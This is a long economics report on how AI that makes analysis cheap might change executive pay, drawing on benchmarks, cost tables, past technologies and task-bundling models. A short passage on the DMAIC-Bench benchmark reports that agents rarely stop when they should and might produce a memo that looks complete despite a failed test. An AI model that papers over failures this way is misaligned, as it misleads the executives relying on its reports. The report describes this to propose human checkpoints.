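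Together, the research tests are good evidence that AI can choose well when experiments are cheap and the company can repeat them. They apply fairly directly to setting prices on a website or wording an advertisement, because Company A could try hundreds of versions in a week. They provide little evidence of how well AI would decide whether to close a plant, which the company can do only once.

### When to stop and when to choose

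Some of the most useful advice an executive can get is to stop a project. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can recognize when to give that advice, using projects with several stages of analysis. Its name comes from define, measure, analyze, improve and control, the steps of a common method for fixing business processes. At 40 points across the projects, the test has two versions of the same situation, with the data changed so that going ahead is right in one and wrong in the other.

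No model got both versions right at more than 7 of the 40 points. At 37 of the 40, models leaned toward carrying on regardless of the data. When they should have stopped, they stopped only 10–25% of the time. They also sometimes made the opposite mistake and repeated an analysis that a check had already confirmed.

Suppose Company A's plan to close the old plant depends on a test of whether the newer one can handle the extra work. An agent with this weakness might record that the newer plant failed the test, calculate the savings anyway, and produce a memo that looks complete. A company can guard against this by having the agent stop after each stage until a person approves the result or it satisfies a fixed rule.

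Models also do badly when the facts that would settle a choice do not exist yet. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) reports a test by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which models chose between very different directions for continuing a piece of work. They chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but only 21.0% of the time when finding it would take substantial further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made little difference overall.

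This matters for pay because executives seldom get the easy decisions. When the evidence already settles a question, someone lower down has usually decided it. But the 21.0% does not prove that human executives are better, since they also have to choose before the evidence is available.

Whether a company has to decide before seeing evidence depends partly on what a trial would cost. Farach notes that cheap parallel trials can turn judgment into computation. If Company A could move one production line for $5 million and watch the customer's reaction for six months, it would learn something about the one-in-five risk before spending the other $155 million. An auditor should therefore check whether each big decision could be tested with a small trial, and mark the decision as judgment only if it couldn't.

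### Testing AI on a company's own decisions

Published tests cannot show how well AI would do at Company A, so the company could test it on past decisions whose outcomes it knows. Staff would give the AI only the documents that were available at the time and ask it what to do.

The evidence so far suggests that Company A should test AI on decisions that never became public, because the training data may include the outcomes of well-known ones. When Epoch AI tried newer models on its research task, their training data probably included the human method, and GPT-6 Astra did better largely because it recalled that method. Company A should also include plans that it was right to abandon, since models are weak at stopping, and should keep the scoring method hidden.

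The sample will be small. If the AI recommended the better option in 14 of 20 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. A test this small can rule out a very bad system, but it cannot show that AI is slightly better than the chief executive. The company also never sees the results of options it rejected, so a panel would have to judge which option was better in some cases.

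### Strategy, forecasts and false confidence

Older studies tested whether AI could evaluate a strategy. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found AI roughly as good as entrepreneurs at writing business plans and roughly as good as investors at rating them. Doshi and colleagues found that individual AI ratings of a business model were often inconsistent, but that the average of many ratings resembled experts' opinions. A company that wants AI's view of a strategy should therefore ask many times in different ways. But agreeing with investors is a lower standard than predicting which companies will succeed, because investors are often wrong.

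An early trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group showed that the effect of AI depends heavily on the task. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) reports that consultants using GPT-4, a model from 2023, completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. But on a business problem the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Today's models are far better, so these figures are out of date, though it is still hard to know in advance which problems AI will get wrong.

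Executives who use AI may also become too confident. In an experiment that Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described in the *Harvard Business Review*, more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and the other half consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the discussion groups. The experiment involved only one company's shares, so it is weak evidence that AI makes forecasts too optimistic in general.

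Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found a similar problem in experiments with a wider range of people. According to Ferreira and Li, participants who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, were right less often and felt much more confident. An executive who would have asked for another month of work might now decide immediately. Measuring AI's benefits without counting these decisions makes AI advice look better than it is.

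As a simple safeguard, executives could write down their own forecast and how sure they are of it before they see the AI's. Company A could then compare both forecasts with the outcome. If executives became more confident after reading the AI's answer but not more accurate, the company would know it had a problem.

Polished writing is no longer a good sign of careful thought either. Ferreira and Li cite an experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2024) in which AI helped less qualified people write like experts, and evaluators became 4–9% less accurate at screening them. A chief executive who used to judge a memo partly by its prose now has to look harder at the content.

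### How many executives use AI

Most executives already use AI, but for little time each week. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, and a quarter did not use it at all. Average use across all executives was 1.5 hours a week. Ferreira and Li report from the same research that adoption among top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives used AI more often than other executives.

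At 1.5 hours a week, an executive would use AI for only a tenth of the time that Company A's audit counted as analysis. Staff may also use AI to prepare papers that the executive reads without knowing how they were made, so a company should ask staff about their use as well to measure AI's full effect on executive work.

### Pricing an acquisition memo

Suppose Company A is thinking of buying a compressor manufacturer for $400 million. It needs a memo on the price, the manufacturer's debts, contracts and customers, and the savings from combining the two businesses.

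AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. If several agents read 100 million tokens, mostly by rereading the same documents, and write 5 million, the bill is $800 plus $200, or $1,000.

The table values staff time at $119 an hour, the salary rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts. The hours and the consultants' fee are assumptions. The fee matches the $2 million that a full study cost Company A in the earlier example.

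| Who writes the memo | Cost of writing | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | $1,000 | 400 hours: $47,600 | $48,600 |
| Company staff | 2,000 hours: $238,000 | 100 hours: $11,900 | $249,900 |
| Consultants | $2,000,000 | 100 hours: $11,900 | $2,011,900 |

The AI version gets more checking because the evidence above suggests that good writing can hide weak results in AI work. Checking makes up 98% of the AI version's cost. Having AI write the memo costs less than half a percent of what staff would cost, but with checking included, the AI memo costs about a fifth as much as the staff one. Jaffe and Sherburn found a much larger saving, with AI attempts costing a thirtieth as much as human ones, but a program scored the work in their experiments at almost no cost.

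Further price cuts would hardly matter for this memo. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But if usage became 90% cheaper, Company A would save only $900 on the memo, while halving the checking time would save $23,800. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is not worth its price for many tasks. The price is easily justified for an acquisition memo, because a slightly better model that saves ten hours of checking would be worth more than the whole usage bill.

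Mistakes can cost more than the analysis itself. Suppose a bad memo would lead Company A to overpay by 5%, or $20 million. If using AI raised the chance of this by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $200,000. That would cancel almost all of the saving compared with staff, but only about a tenth of the saving compared with consultants. The same calculation applies to time spent checking. Another 100 hours costs $11,900, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $20 million mistake by more than 0.06 percentage points.

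None of these totals includes the chief executive's own time. At 62.5 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, Company A's chief executive costs about $5,300 an hour. If the decision takes 20 hours, that time costs $107,000, which is more than twice the cost of the AI memo but less than half the cost of the staff version.

### What has happened to consultants' prices

Little public evidence exists on what consultants charged in 2025 and 2026, because most firms negotiate fees privately. The clearest case comes from auditing, a related business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that KPMG, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI. The fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000, or about 14%. This shows that a well-informed client can negotiate a discount by citing AI savings, but KPMG knows far more about the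 cost of an audit than most clients do about the cost of advice.

A company can get better evidence from its own invoices. It could compare what it paid for an acquisition study in 2024 with a current quote for a study with the same number of interviews, depth of financial review and team seniority. If consultants charge the same but deliver twice as much, the price of analysis has halved.

Consultants also sell more than analysis, including experience of similar deals and an outside name that directors can point to if a decision goes wrong. If their fees stay high for years after clients can get the same analysis from AI for $50,000, analysis was probably never most of what clients were buying. Consultants' fees could give an early hint about executive pay, since companies can renegotiate a consulting contract much sooner than they replace a chief executive. The hint would be imperfect,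 because a few well-known consulting firms might keep their fees high only because they face little competition.

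## Choosing a past technology to forecast from

Tests can measure how much analysis AI does, but they can't show what will happen to the pay of executives who used to do that analysis or ask for it. Earlier technologies provide some evidence. Computers took routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Television made a few entertainers rich and put many others out of work. A forecaster has to decide which of these cases an executive's job resembles, and the answer can differ between two executives at the same company.

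### The 1958 forecast

In 1958 two management professors, Leavitt and Whisler, predicted that computers would thin out middle management and move decisions to the top of the company. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) explains the reasoning behind such forecasts. Middle managers mostly carried information between senior executives and the people running operations, so executives would need fewer of them once computers could carry it. A few middle managers would move up to the top, most would move down into routine supervision, and companies would be shaped like hourglasses.

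Of the 16 studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed, seven suggested that computers reduced the number of middle managers, and nine suggested that they increased it. Whisler found fewer levels of management and more central control at 19 insurance companies. But at a shoe manufacturer that computerized its planning, clerical staff fell by 17% while the number of managers rose by more than 22%. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for an increase was stronger but did not consider the question settled, partly because the studies rarely defined "middle manager".

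They suggested that the effect depended on who controlled the computers and what work the managers did. Senior executives who controlled computing could use it to replace managers whose work was routine. Middle managers who controlled computing and whose decisions were less routine could use it to expand their departments. A study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers fits this explanation. Manufacturers with computers at their plants tended to make more decisions locally, and those with computers at head office tended to make more decisions centrally.

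Forecasts of the end of middle management continued anyway. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker wrote that middle management began a twenty-year boom just as experts were predicting its disappearance. In 1988 he himself forecast that American companies would cut more than 60% of their middle managers within a decade. Many companies did shrink, and *Middle Management Downsizing* notes that nearly all of the 1,000 largest US firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. Yet according to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), the number of US managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, roughly twice as fast as total employment. That group is much broader than middle management, but its growth is hard to reconcile with a 60% cut.

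Leavitt and Whisler correctly predicted that computers would carry information, but they mistakenly treated this task as most of a manager's job. A forecaster who treats analysis as most of an executive's job could make the same mistake.

### Bookkeeping and stock control

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine work that computers would later do, such as recording transactions and calculating prices. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared what happened to the two occupations. Pay in the table is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

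| Job | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Their explanation is that computers left the two jobs with different kinds of work. Software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks, who then spent more of their time on harder problems, such as accounts that did not match. People who were good at filing but poor at solving problems no longer suited the job, so fewer people qualified, and employers paid more for those who did. Inventory clerks lost the hardest part of their work, tracking stock and calculating prices. They were left mainly with counting and shelving, which many more people could do, so their pay fell.

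To test this explanation more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each description were. When a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18%, and 10% more tasks went with about 3% more pay. But changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remained after accounting for other factors, so the results are a better guide to the direction of a pay change than to its size.

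The 18% figure is especially unreliable for executives, so a forecaster can use Autor and Thompson's reasoning but not their percentages. Official descriptions of executives' work use ordinary phrases such as "improve efficiency", which the method scores as requiring little expertise. Among managers and executives, jobs with higher expertise scores tended to pay less, which Autor and Thompson attribute to the vague descriptions.

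The study measured tasks rather than authority, but the tasks that remained suggest who made the decisions. Accounting clerks still had to decide how to resolve a discrepancy, while inventory workers increasingly followed instructions from software. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) quotes an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse in 2013 as saying "we don't think for ourselves". Robots are now taking over the physical work there, which could make the remaining jobs more technical and better paid. The same job can therefore lose pay and later regain it as machines take over different parts. An executive job could instead gain pay and later lose it, if AI takes over the routine papers first and the difficult choices afterward.

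Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. Proofreading is a minor task for a professor but a skilled one for an editorial assistant. Similarly, valuing an acquisition is a supporting task for Company A's chief executive, who can delegate it, but it may be the main skill of the analyst who does it.

Counting the tasks that a machine could do misses this difference. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that in 2013 Frey and Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them. The government expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%.

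### Online booking and travel agents

Travelers once relied on travel agents to search for flights, compare hotels and issue tickets. When websites made these tasks easy, customers began to do them themselves and to make many decisions about ordinary trips without an agent. US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved toward luxury and complicated trips and began to charge planning fees.

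Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Silicon Continent concludes that agents earn more because software took over the easy part of their work and left them the valuable part, as it did for accounting clerks.

Another explanation is that the better-paid agents stayed while the others left. Suppose there were 100 agents in 2000. The 40 best-paid earned 99% of the private-sector average and the other 60 earned 79%, so the overall average was 87%. If the 60 then left and nothing else changed, the average would rise to 99% without any agent getting a raise relative to other workers. We therefore can't tell from the rise in average earnings alone whether online booking made anyone's skills more valuable.

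A researcher would need to follow the same travel agents over time, including those who left, and track their hours to separate the two explanations, because higher weekly earnings could come from working more hours. Without that evidence, travel agents are a useful example of how a job can shrink and change, but a poor basis for forecasting pay.

The same problem could affect executive pay data. Suppose a company has five division heads who earn $2, $2, $3, $4 and $4 million, and AI allows it to manage without the two lowest-paid. Average pay would rise from $3 million to $3.7 million, or 22%, though nobody got a raise. A pay survey that counts only current executives would show this as pay growth.

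### Television and entertainers

Before television, performers worked in theaters that held between 400 and 12,000 people. The average early local television station could reach about 62,000. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the arrival of these stations to test a theory that the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed in 1981. Rosen argued that when technology lets the best people serve many more customers, their incomes rise sharply and less talented people lose work.

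Early stations had to film near their antennas, so each one mainly affected performers in its own area. Koenig compared 722 local labor markets using census data from 1940 to 1970. The launch of a station had these effects:

- The share of local entertainers who were among the best-paid 1% of all Americans doubled, from about 4% to 8%.
- The share just below them, between the 95th and 99th percentiles, rose by about half, though this could be due to chance.
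- Fewer entertainers had middling incomes, and more had low ones.
- Employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a signal, although the true figure could plausibly be as low as 1% or over 20%.

The spread of television provides some of the best evidence on any past technology, because accidents of regulation created a comparison group. In 1948 the US regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped approving stations for about four years. Top incomes among entertainers did not rise in the places whose stations it blocked. Other high-paid workers, such as doctors and engineers, did not gain where stations opened, so a local boom is unlikely to explain the rise in entertainers' incomes there.

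The gains also disappeared when local filming ended. Videotape, introduced in 1956, let producers film in a few national centers. The organist Korla Pandit had been a local television star in Los Angeles, but by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

Koenig found that television barely raised top entertainers' pay in areas with a single station. Where several stations operated, the increase was large, though imprecisely measured. If AI lets a chief executive run a much larger business, the company might likewise keep most of the benefit unless other companies bid for that person. Such bids may be rare, since Jenter and Cziraki found that large companies rarely hire each other's chief executives.

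Television also changed who chose the performers. Local stations joined theaters as important buyers of talent, and after 1956 national producers made more of the choices. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig adds that these effects occur only where a few ordinary performers cannot replace one very good one. An executive's work may meet this condition when only one person can make a decision, such as whether to buy a rival. Reviewing contracts is less likely to meet it, because a company can divide that work among several competent people.

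### On-board computers in trucks

A driver who owns a truck has a good reason to look after it. A hired driver may drive too fast and wear it out, because somebody else pays for the repairs. In the late 1980s, American trucking companies began to install on-board computers that recorded how people drove. Some also sent dispatchers each truck's location.

In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard found that drivers owned fewer trucks as on-board computers spread, especially trucks used for long trips. Companies could now check a hired driver's behavior directly, so they had less need for the driver to own the truck. When ownership moved from the driver to the company, the company also took over decisions about the truck. An earlier version of the paper (Baker and Hubbard 2000) also found that hired drivers drove better when their trucks had the computers.

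In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard found that different features of the computers had opposite effects on who carried the goods between 1987 and 1997. Features that helped companies check on drivers encouraged manufacturers and retailers to use their own trucks. Features that helped dispatchers find the best use for each truck encouraged the same businesses to hire trucking firms, which could fill a returning truck with another customer's goods. An AI system may also include several features, so a forecaster should consider each one separately.

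These studies mainly concern ownership, so they give no percentage for a pay forecast, but they do suggest how monitoring could affect the shares in an executive's pay. Like a driver who owns the truck, an executive who owns shares bears part of the cost of their own careless work, even when the board cannot see it. If AI could show the board how carefully an executive checks large plans, the board might offer fewer shares and more cash. Company A could then save some or all of its $1.9 million premium for uncertain pay.

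That saving depends on what the board can see. A truck's speed is a good sign of how someone is driving, but the hours an executive spends reading reports are a poor sign of how good the decision is. Executives might also open every report because they know the system counts them. A board that cut their shares on this evidence could end up with busy executives who make worse decisions.

### Scores for borrowers and job applicants

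Credit scores and hiring tests are closer to AI analysis than bookkeeping software is, because they recommend a decision. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studied a company that made car loans through its own dealerships. Automated scoring raised the company's profit by about $1,000 per loan. Profits also became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the score made up for weak local knowledge at some of them.

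In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could ignore the rating. After companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often passed over applicants with better ratings hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers who had similar applicants.

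A manager might have a good reason to override a test, such as something the applicant said in an interview. But if managers usually had such reasons, those who overrode the test more often should have done at least as well as the others. The results suggest that many overrides came from bias or mistakes. Some may still have been right, and how long someone stays is only a rough measure of whether the hire was a good decision.

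Neither study directly estimates the effect on managers' pay. If a score narrows the gap between the best manager and the next best, the assignment model predicts a smaller premium for the best. Authority could also move toward whoever designs the score and sets the rules for overriding it, even if local managers still sign the forms.

Company A could use this evidence for decisions it makes often, such as how much credit to give each of 2,000 refrigerator dealers. It could let regional managers override an AI recommendation, then compare unpaid bills among managers with similar dealers. If those who overrode the AI most often lost the most money, it could require a second signature for overrides. This method would not work for closing a plant, because the company makes that decision too rarely to compare the results.

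### Business software and networks

Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) studied American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They found that plant managers and workers had more freedom to make decisions where computer-based information tools were better, and less where communication tools, such as company networks, were better.

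People lower down in a company solve the problems they can and pass the rest up. Suppose a plant manager runs short of compressors. An information tool, such as software that shows the stock and costs at every plant, may let the manager solve the problem without asking for help. A communication tool, such as video calling, makes it easier to ask head office, which may then make the decision itself.

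Companies with more of one tool may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the pattern. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by using distance from the place where a leading type of business software originated and differences in telecommunications costs between countries. The results became stronger, which makes the two opposite effects more believable. But the study measured freedom to decide and span of control, not managers' pay.

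In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2006) examined more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and there were fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. Division heads who moved closer to the top received higher pay and more long-term incentives, such as shares.

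Rajan and Wulf interpret the changes as giving division heads more authority. But a chief executive might also remove a layer to watch the divisions more closely, so a company's organization chart cannot show who makes the decisions. The study does not isolate the effect of computers, and companies may have promoted the division heads whose businesses mattered most. Still, it covers one of the few past cases in which the people whose pay changed were executives.

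AI works as both kinds of tool. It can answer a plant manager's questions, and it can summarize every plant's problems for the chief executive. Company A could find out which effect is stronger by counting requests for approval. If plant managers sent head office 40 requests a month before AI and 25 afterward, for a similar number of problems, they would probably be making more decisions themselves. The company should also check whether head office has begun to intervene without being asked.

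### Four questions for matching a job to a case

A forecaster can match an executive's job to past cases by asking four questions:

1. **Does AI take the expert part?** If it does, begin with the inventory clerks, whose pay fell. If it takes only supporting work, begin with the accounting clerks, whose pay rose.
2. **Does AI widen one person's reach?** If one executive can do the work of several, and companies compete for the best ones, begin with television.
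3. **Does AI make effort visible?** If the board can see directly what shares or bonuses now reward, begin with trucking.
4. **Does AI make advice available lower down?** If so, begin with business software where people may act on the advice as they see fit, and with scoring where they need permission to ignore it.

Counting candidates helps answer question 1. Suppose 200 people could persuade Company A's divisions to follow a plan, but only 50 could also value an acquisition. If AI takes over the valuations, the number of candidates for head of strategy rises from 50 to 200, which should push pay down. If AI only formats the presentations, which all 50 could already do, the number stays at 50 and each has more time for difficult work.

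Experiments can improve the count. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes a test by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 453 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT cut the average time for a writing task from 27 minutes to 17 and raised the quality. People who had scored poorly on an earlier task gained the most. This suggests AI can bring more people up to the standard for written analysis. The test used an early model and short tasks, so it cannot show how many more people could run a company's finances.

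The four questions would have helped in 1958. Leavitt and Whisler in effect answered yes to question 1, because they believed that a middle manager's job was mostly carrying information. That answer fits some of the insurance companies, but not companies where middle managers mainly made difficult decisions and computers took over their paperwork. A forecaster who had asked the question separately for each kind of manager would have expected gains as well as losses.

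People can easily choose a past case because it supports a forecast they have already made. To guard against this, two people could answer the questions separately, using the executive's calendar and job description, before either looks at the pay results. If they disagree about question 1, the forecast should include both the accounting clerks and the inventory clerks.

### Different cases for different executives

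The table applies the questions to four executives at Company A. The answers are assumptions about how the company divides its work, and they could differ at another company.

| Executive | Expert part taken? | Wider reach? | Effort more visible? | Advice lower down? | Begin with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mostly not | Possibly | A little | Yes | Accounting clerks and television |
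| Finance chief | Partly | A little | Partly | Yes | Both kinds of clerk |
| Head of strategy | Mostly | Possibly | Partly | Yes | Inventory clerks |
| Division head | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Television, trucking and business software |

In the earlier audit, analysis takes about a quarter of the chief executive's hours, and much of it supports decisions and conversations that AI does not replace. The accounting clerks are therefore a reasonable starting point. The television comparison becomes relevant only if AI lets one person run a larger company well. Just reading more reports would not extend the chief executive's reach much.

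If the head of strategy's skill lies mostly in studying markets and valuing acquisitions, and AI does both well, more people could do the job, as happened with inventory clerks. But if the job is mainly to get rival division heads to agree on a plan, accounting clerks are a better comparison. A company can find out which is true by looking at why it turned down its last few candidates. If most failed on analysis, AI should increase the number who qualify.

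AI can prepare forecasts and examine contracts, which would make a finance chief's technical skill less scarce. But lenders still have to trust the finance chief, who also has to answer for the accounts. Pay could rise if the company struggled to find people for that part of the job, or fall if technical skill was the main reason the job was hard to fill.

AI could reduce the number of division heads while raising the pay of those who remain. Suppose Company A has six equal divisions, and AI lets one person run two of them, so the company needs three division heads instead of six. If their pay followed the cube-root rule for company size, each would earn 26% more for running a business twice as large, while the total cost of division heads would fall by 37%. The next pay survey would include only the three who kept their jobs.

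Those who stayed might also receive fewer shares if head office could monitor their work more closely. AI advice could let plant managers make decisions that used to go to the division head. The past cases therefore point to different outcomes for this job, and a forecaster would have to decide which effect is largest, since averaging them would hide the differences.

### Where AI may not follow the pattern

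Most earlier software did only what people could write down as rules. Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this limit protected work that people know how to do but cannot fully describe, such as making a persuasive argument. Accounting clerks gained because computers could not do the harder part of their job. Executives may not keep that protection, because AI learns from examples and can sometimes do such work without anyone writing the rules.

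Scoring systems recommended decisions, but only from a fixed set of choices, such as whether to make a loan. AI can propose a choice nobody had considered, such as renting out Company A's oldest plant instead of closing it. No past case shows what happens to executive pay when a cheap tool supplies both the options and a recommendation. The accounting clerks are therefore a good match only while AI remains weak at the decisions the executive still makes. A forecaster should answer question 1 again whenever tests show that AI has clearly improved at those decisions, such as when to stop a project.

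Timing is also uncertain. Autor and Thompson's comparison covers nearly forty years. A study that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed found that companies could take up to five years to feel the full effect of investing in computers. If executive pay has not changed two years after a company adopts AI, that is weak evidence that it never will. AI may spread faster than earlier software, but boards still negotiate executive pay, often under contracts lasting several years.

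Finally, most of these cases concern workers with much less influence over their pay than a chief executive has. The accounting clerks' case can help to forecast the part of Company A's $16 million that pays for scarce skill, and the truck drivers' case the part that pays for risk, but neither is a good guide to rent extraction. If $2 million of the package were rent, applying the clerks' 39% raise to the full $16 million would add $780,000 by treating that rent as pay for skill.

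## Working out how cheap analysis changes the value of the rest of the job

Past technologies raised some people's pay and lowered other people's, depending on what work was left for people to do. Economists have built models of how AI could do the same to managers and experts. In some models, cheap analysis raises executive pay because good judgment becomes more useful or because executives get capable new subordinates. In others, it lowers pay because more people can do what remains of the job or because boards become less likely to dismiss the executive. The economists did not fit these theoretical models to data on executive pay, so the models can show which facts to look for but not how large the change will be.

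### Splitting the analysis from the job

A bundle is the set of tasks that make up one job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person who still does both tasks or do one alone and leave the other to the person. They call the bundle weak if separating the tasks costs little and strong if it costs a lot.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) provides a way to calculate whether it is cheaper to give a job to one worker or split it between several. A worker with two skills is paid for both all day, even in hours that need only one. Splitting the job avoids this waste but adds hand-offs, where one worker has to spend time understanding what another has done.

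Suppose an acquisition plan at Company A needs 10 hours of analysis and 10 hours of judgment. The market pays $100 an hour for skill in analysis and $300 an hour for judgment. A person with both skills earns $400 an hour, so 20 hours of their work costs $8,000. Two specialists would cost $4,000, but the judgment specialist needs 15 more hours to understand the analyst's work, which brings the total to $8,500. Company A gives the whole job to one person because that costs $500 less.

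AI then makes two cheaper arrangements possible. A person with both skills can use AI to finish the analysis in 4 hours, which brings the cost of the plan down to $5,600. Or AI can do all the analysis alone, at almost no cost, for someone who has only judgment. The cheaper choice depends on how long that person needs to understand the AI's work:

| Hours to understand the AI's analysis | Cost if AI does the analysis alone | Cost if one person does both with AI | Result |
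|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,200 | $5,600 | The job narrows and pays $300 an hour |
| 12 | $6,600 | $5,600 | The job stays whole and pays $400 an hour |

The two arrangements cost the same if an executive takes 8 hours and 40 minutes to understand an AI's plan well enough to defend it to the board. Company A could measure the real figure by timing an executive doing it.

In both rows, each plan takes 14 hours of a person's time instead of 20, so Company A would need 43% more plans to keep that person fully occupied. Garicano and colleagues find that AI replaces workers in weak bundles when lower prices don't increase demand for the product enough. In strong bundles, the person stays in the job and keeps more of the revenue.

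Silicon Continent describes three conditions that make a bundle stronger, and all of them can apply to executives:

- **Nobody knows which task will come next.** A routine call about a late delivery of refrigerators can turn into a negotiation over the whole contract. Managers at a Chinese customer service firm kept people on routine calls for this reason, because switching between AI and staff would have cost too much.
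- **Doing one task improves another.** An executive who has worked through the repair records may ask better questions about closing the plant.
- **Nobody can separate the contributions.** If AI makes the forecast, an executive makes the decision and the plan fails, the board may not be able to tell which of them was wrong.

Pay may rise if the job's tasks stay bundled. Gans and Goldfarb, whose paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), model work in which doing one task poorly reduces the value of doing the others well. Suppose the best possible decision about the plant is worth $100 million, and Company A's analysis is 80% as good as it could be and its judgment 70%. Its decision is then worth $56 million ($100 million × 0.8 × 0.7). Raising judgment to 80% would add $8 million. If AI had already raised analysis to 95%, the same improvement would add $9.5 million,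 or 19% more.

The executive can also spend the saved time on the remaining work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to understand what the client wants. But, as with television performers, the company may keep most of the benefit unless other employers would bid for the executive.

A strong bundle stops protecting the job if AI can do all of it better than the person. According to Princeton's summary of a talk by Garicano, AI crosses this threshold quickly in jobs made of clean, checkable tasks, and the price of the work collapses. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, reports that Garicano puts senior managers in the most protected group because their value rests on authority and trust. This classification is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It is a better fit for a chief executive who spends the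 day with people than for a head of strategy who spends it valuing acquisitions.

### When the junior job disappears

A senior job can survive while AI eliminates the jobs below it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. A company that gives an expert easier tasks still pays the expert's wage for them, so it normally hires someone cheaper to do them. If AI makes the easier tasks quick but using it well requires the expert's knowledge of the situation, the company may give those tasks back to the expert and stop hiring the junior worker.

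At Company A, for example, the head of strategy might have six analysts. AI can do their calculations, but only the head knows why the board rejected the last two plans, and explaining this to the analysts takes longer than running the AI. So the head takes over the analysis, and the six analysts lose their jobs. The head's most expert task is still persuading the divisions to agree on a plan, so in Gans's model the head's pay changes only if the market price of that expertise changes.

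Recent employment figures look similar. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. In another study, companies that adopted AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. These studies cover workers in general and do not show what happened to executives' pay.

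Employing fewer analysts could eventually make executives scarcer. If one analyst in 30 later qualified to run a strategy department, an industry that cut its analysts from 600 to 300 would have 10 candidates instead of 20. That could raise executive pay under the assignment model, though not for a decade or more, and companies might find other ways to train people. A forecaster should therefore leave this effect out of next year's figure.

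### AI as a subordinate or as the expert

In Garicano's knowledge hierarchy model (2000), people solve the problems they can and pass the rest to an expert with limited time, as plant managers do with head office.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model. Each person solves a share z of problems, and AI solves a share z_AI. Handling a question takes a share h of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. An expert can therefore support 1/[h(1 − z)] workers who each solve a share z alone. Better workers ask less often, so the expert can support more of them.

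AI that works autonomously can take on problems itself and pass up those it cannot solve. An expert who supervises such AI agents earns

wage = (z − z_AI) / [h(1 − z_AI)]

where z is the expert's own knowledge. This is the number of agents the expert can support, multiplied by the extra problems each one solves with the expert's help. Other AI can only give advice, so a person has to do the work.

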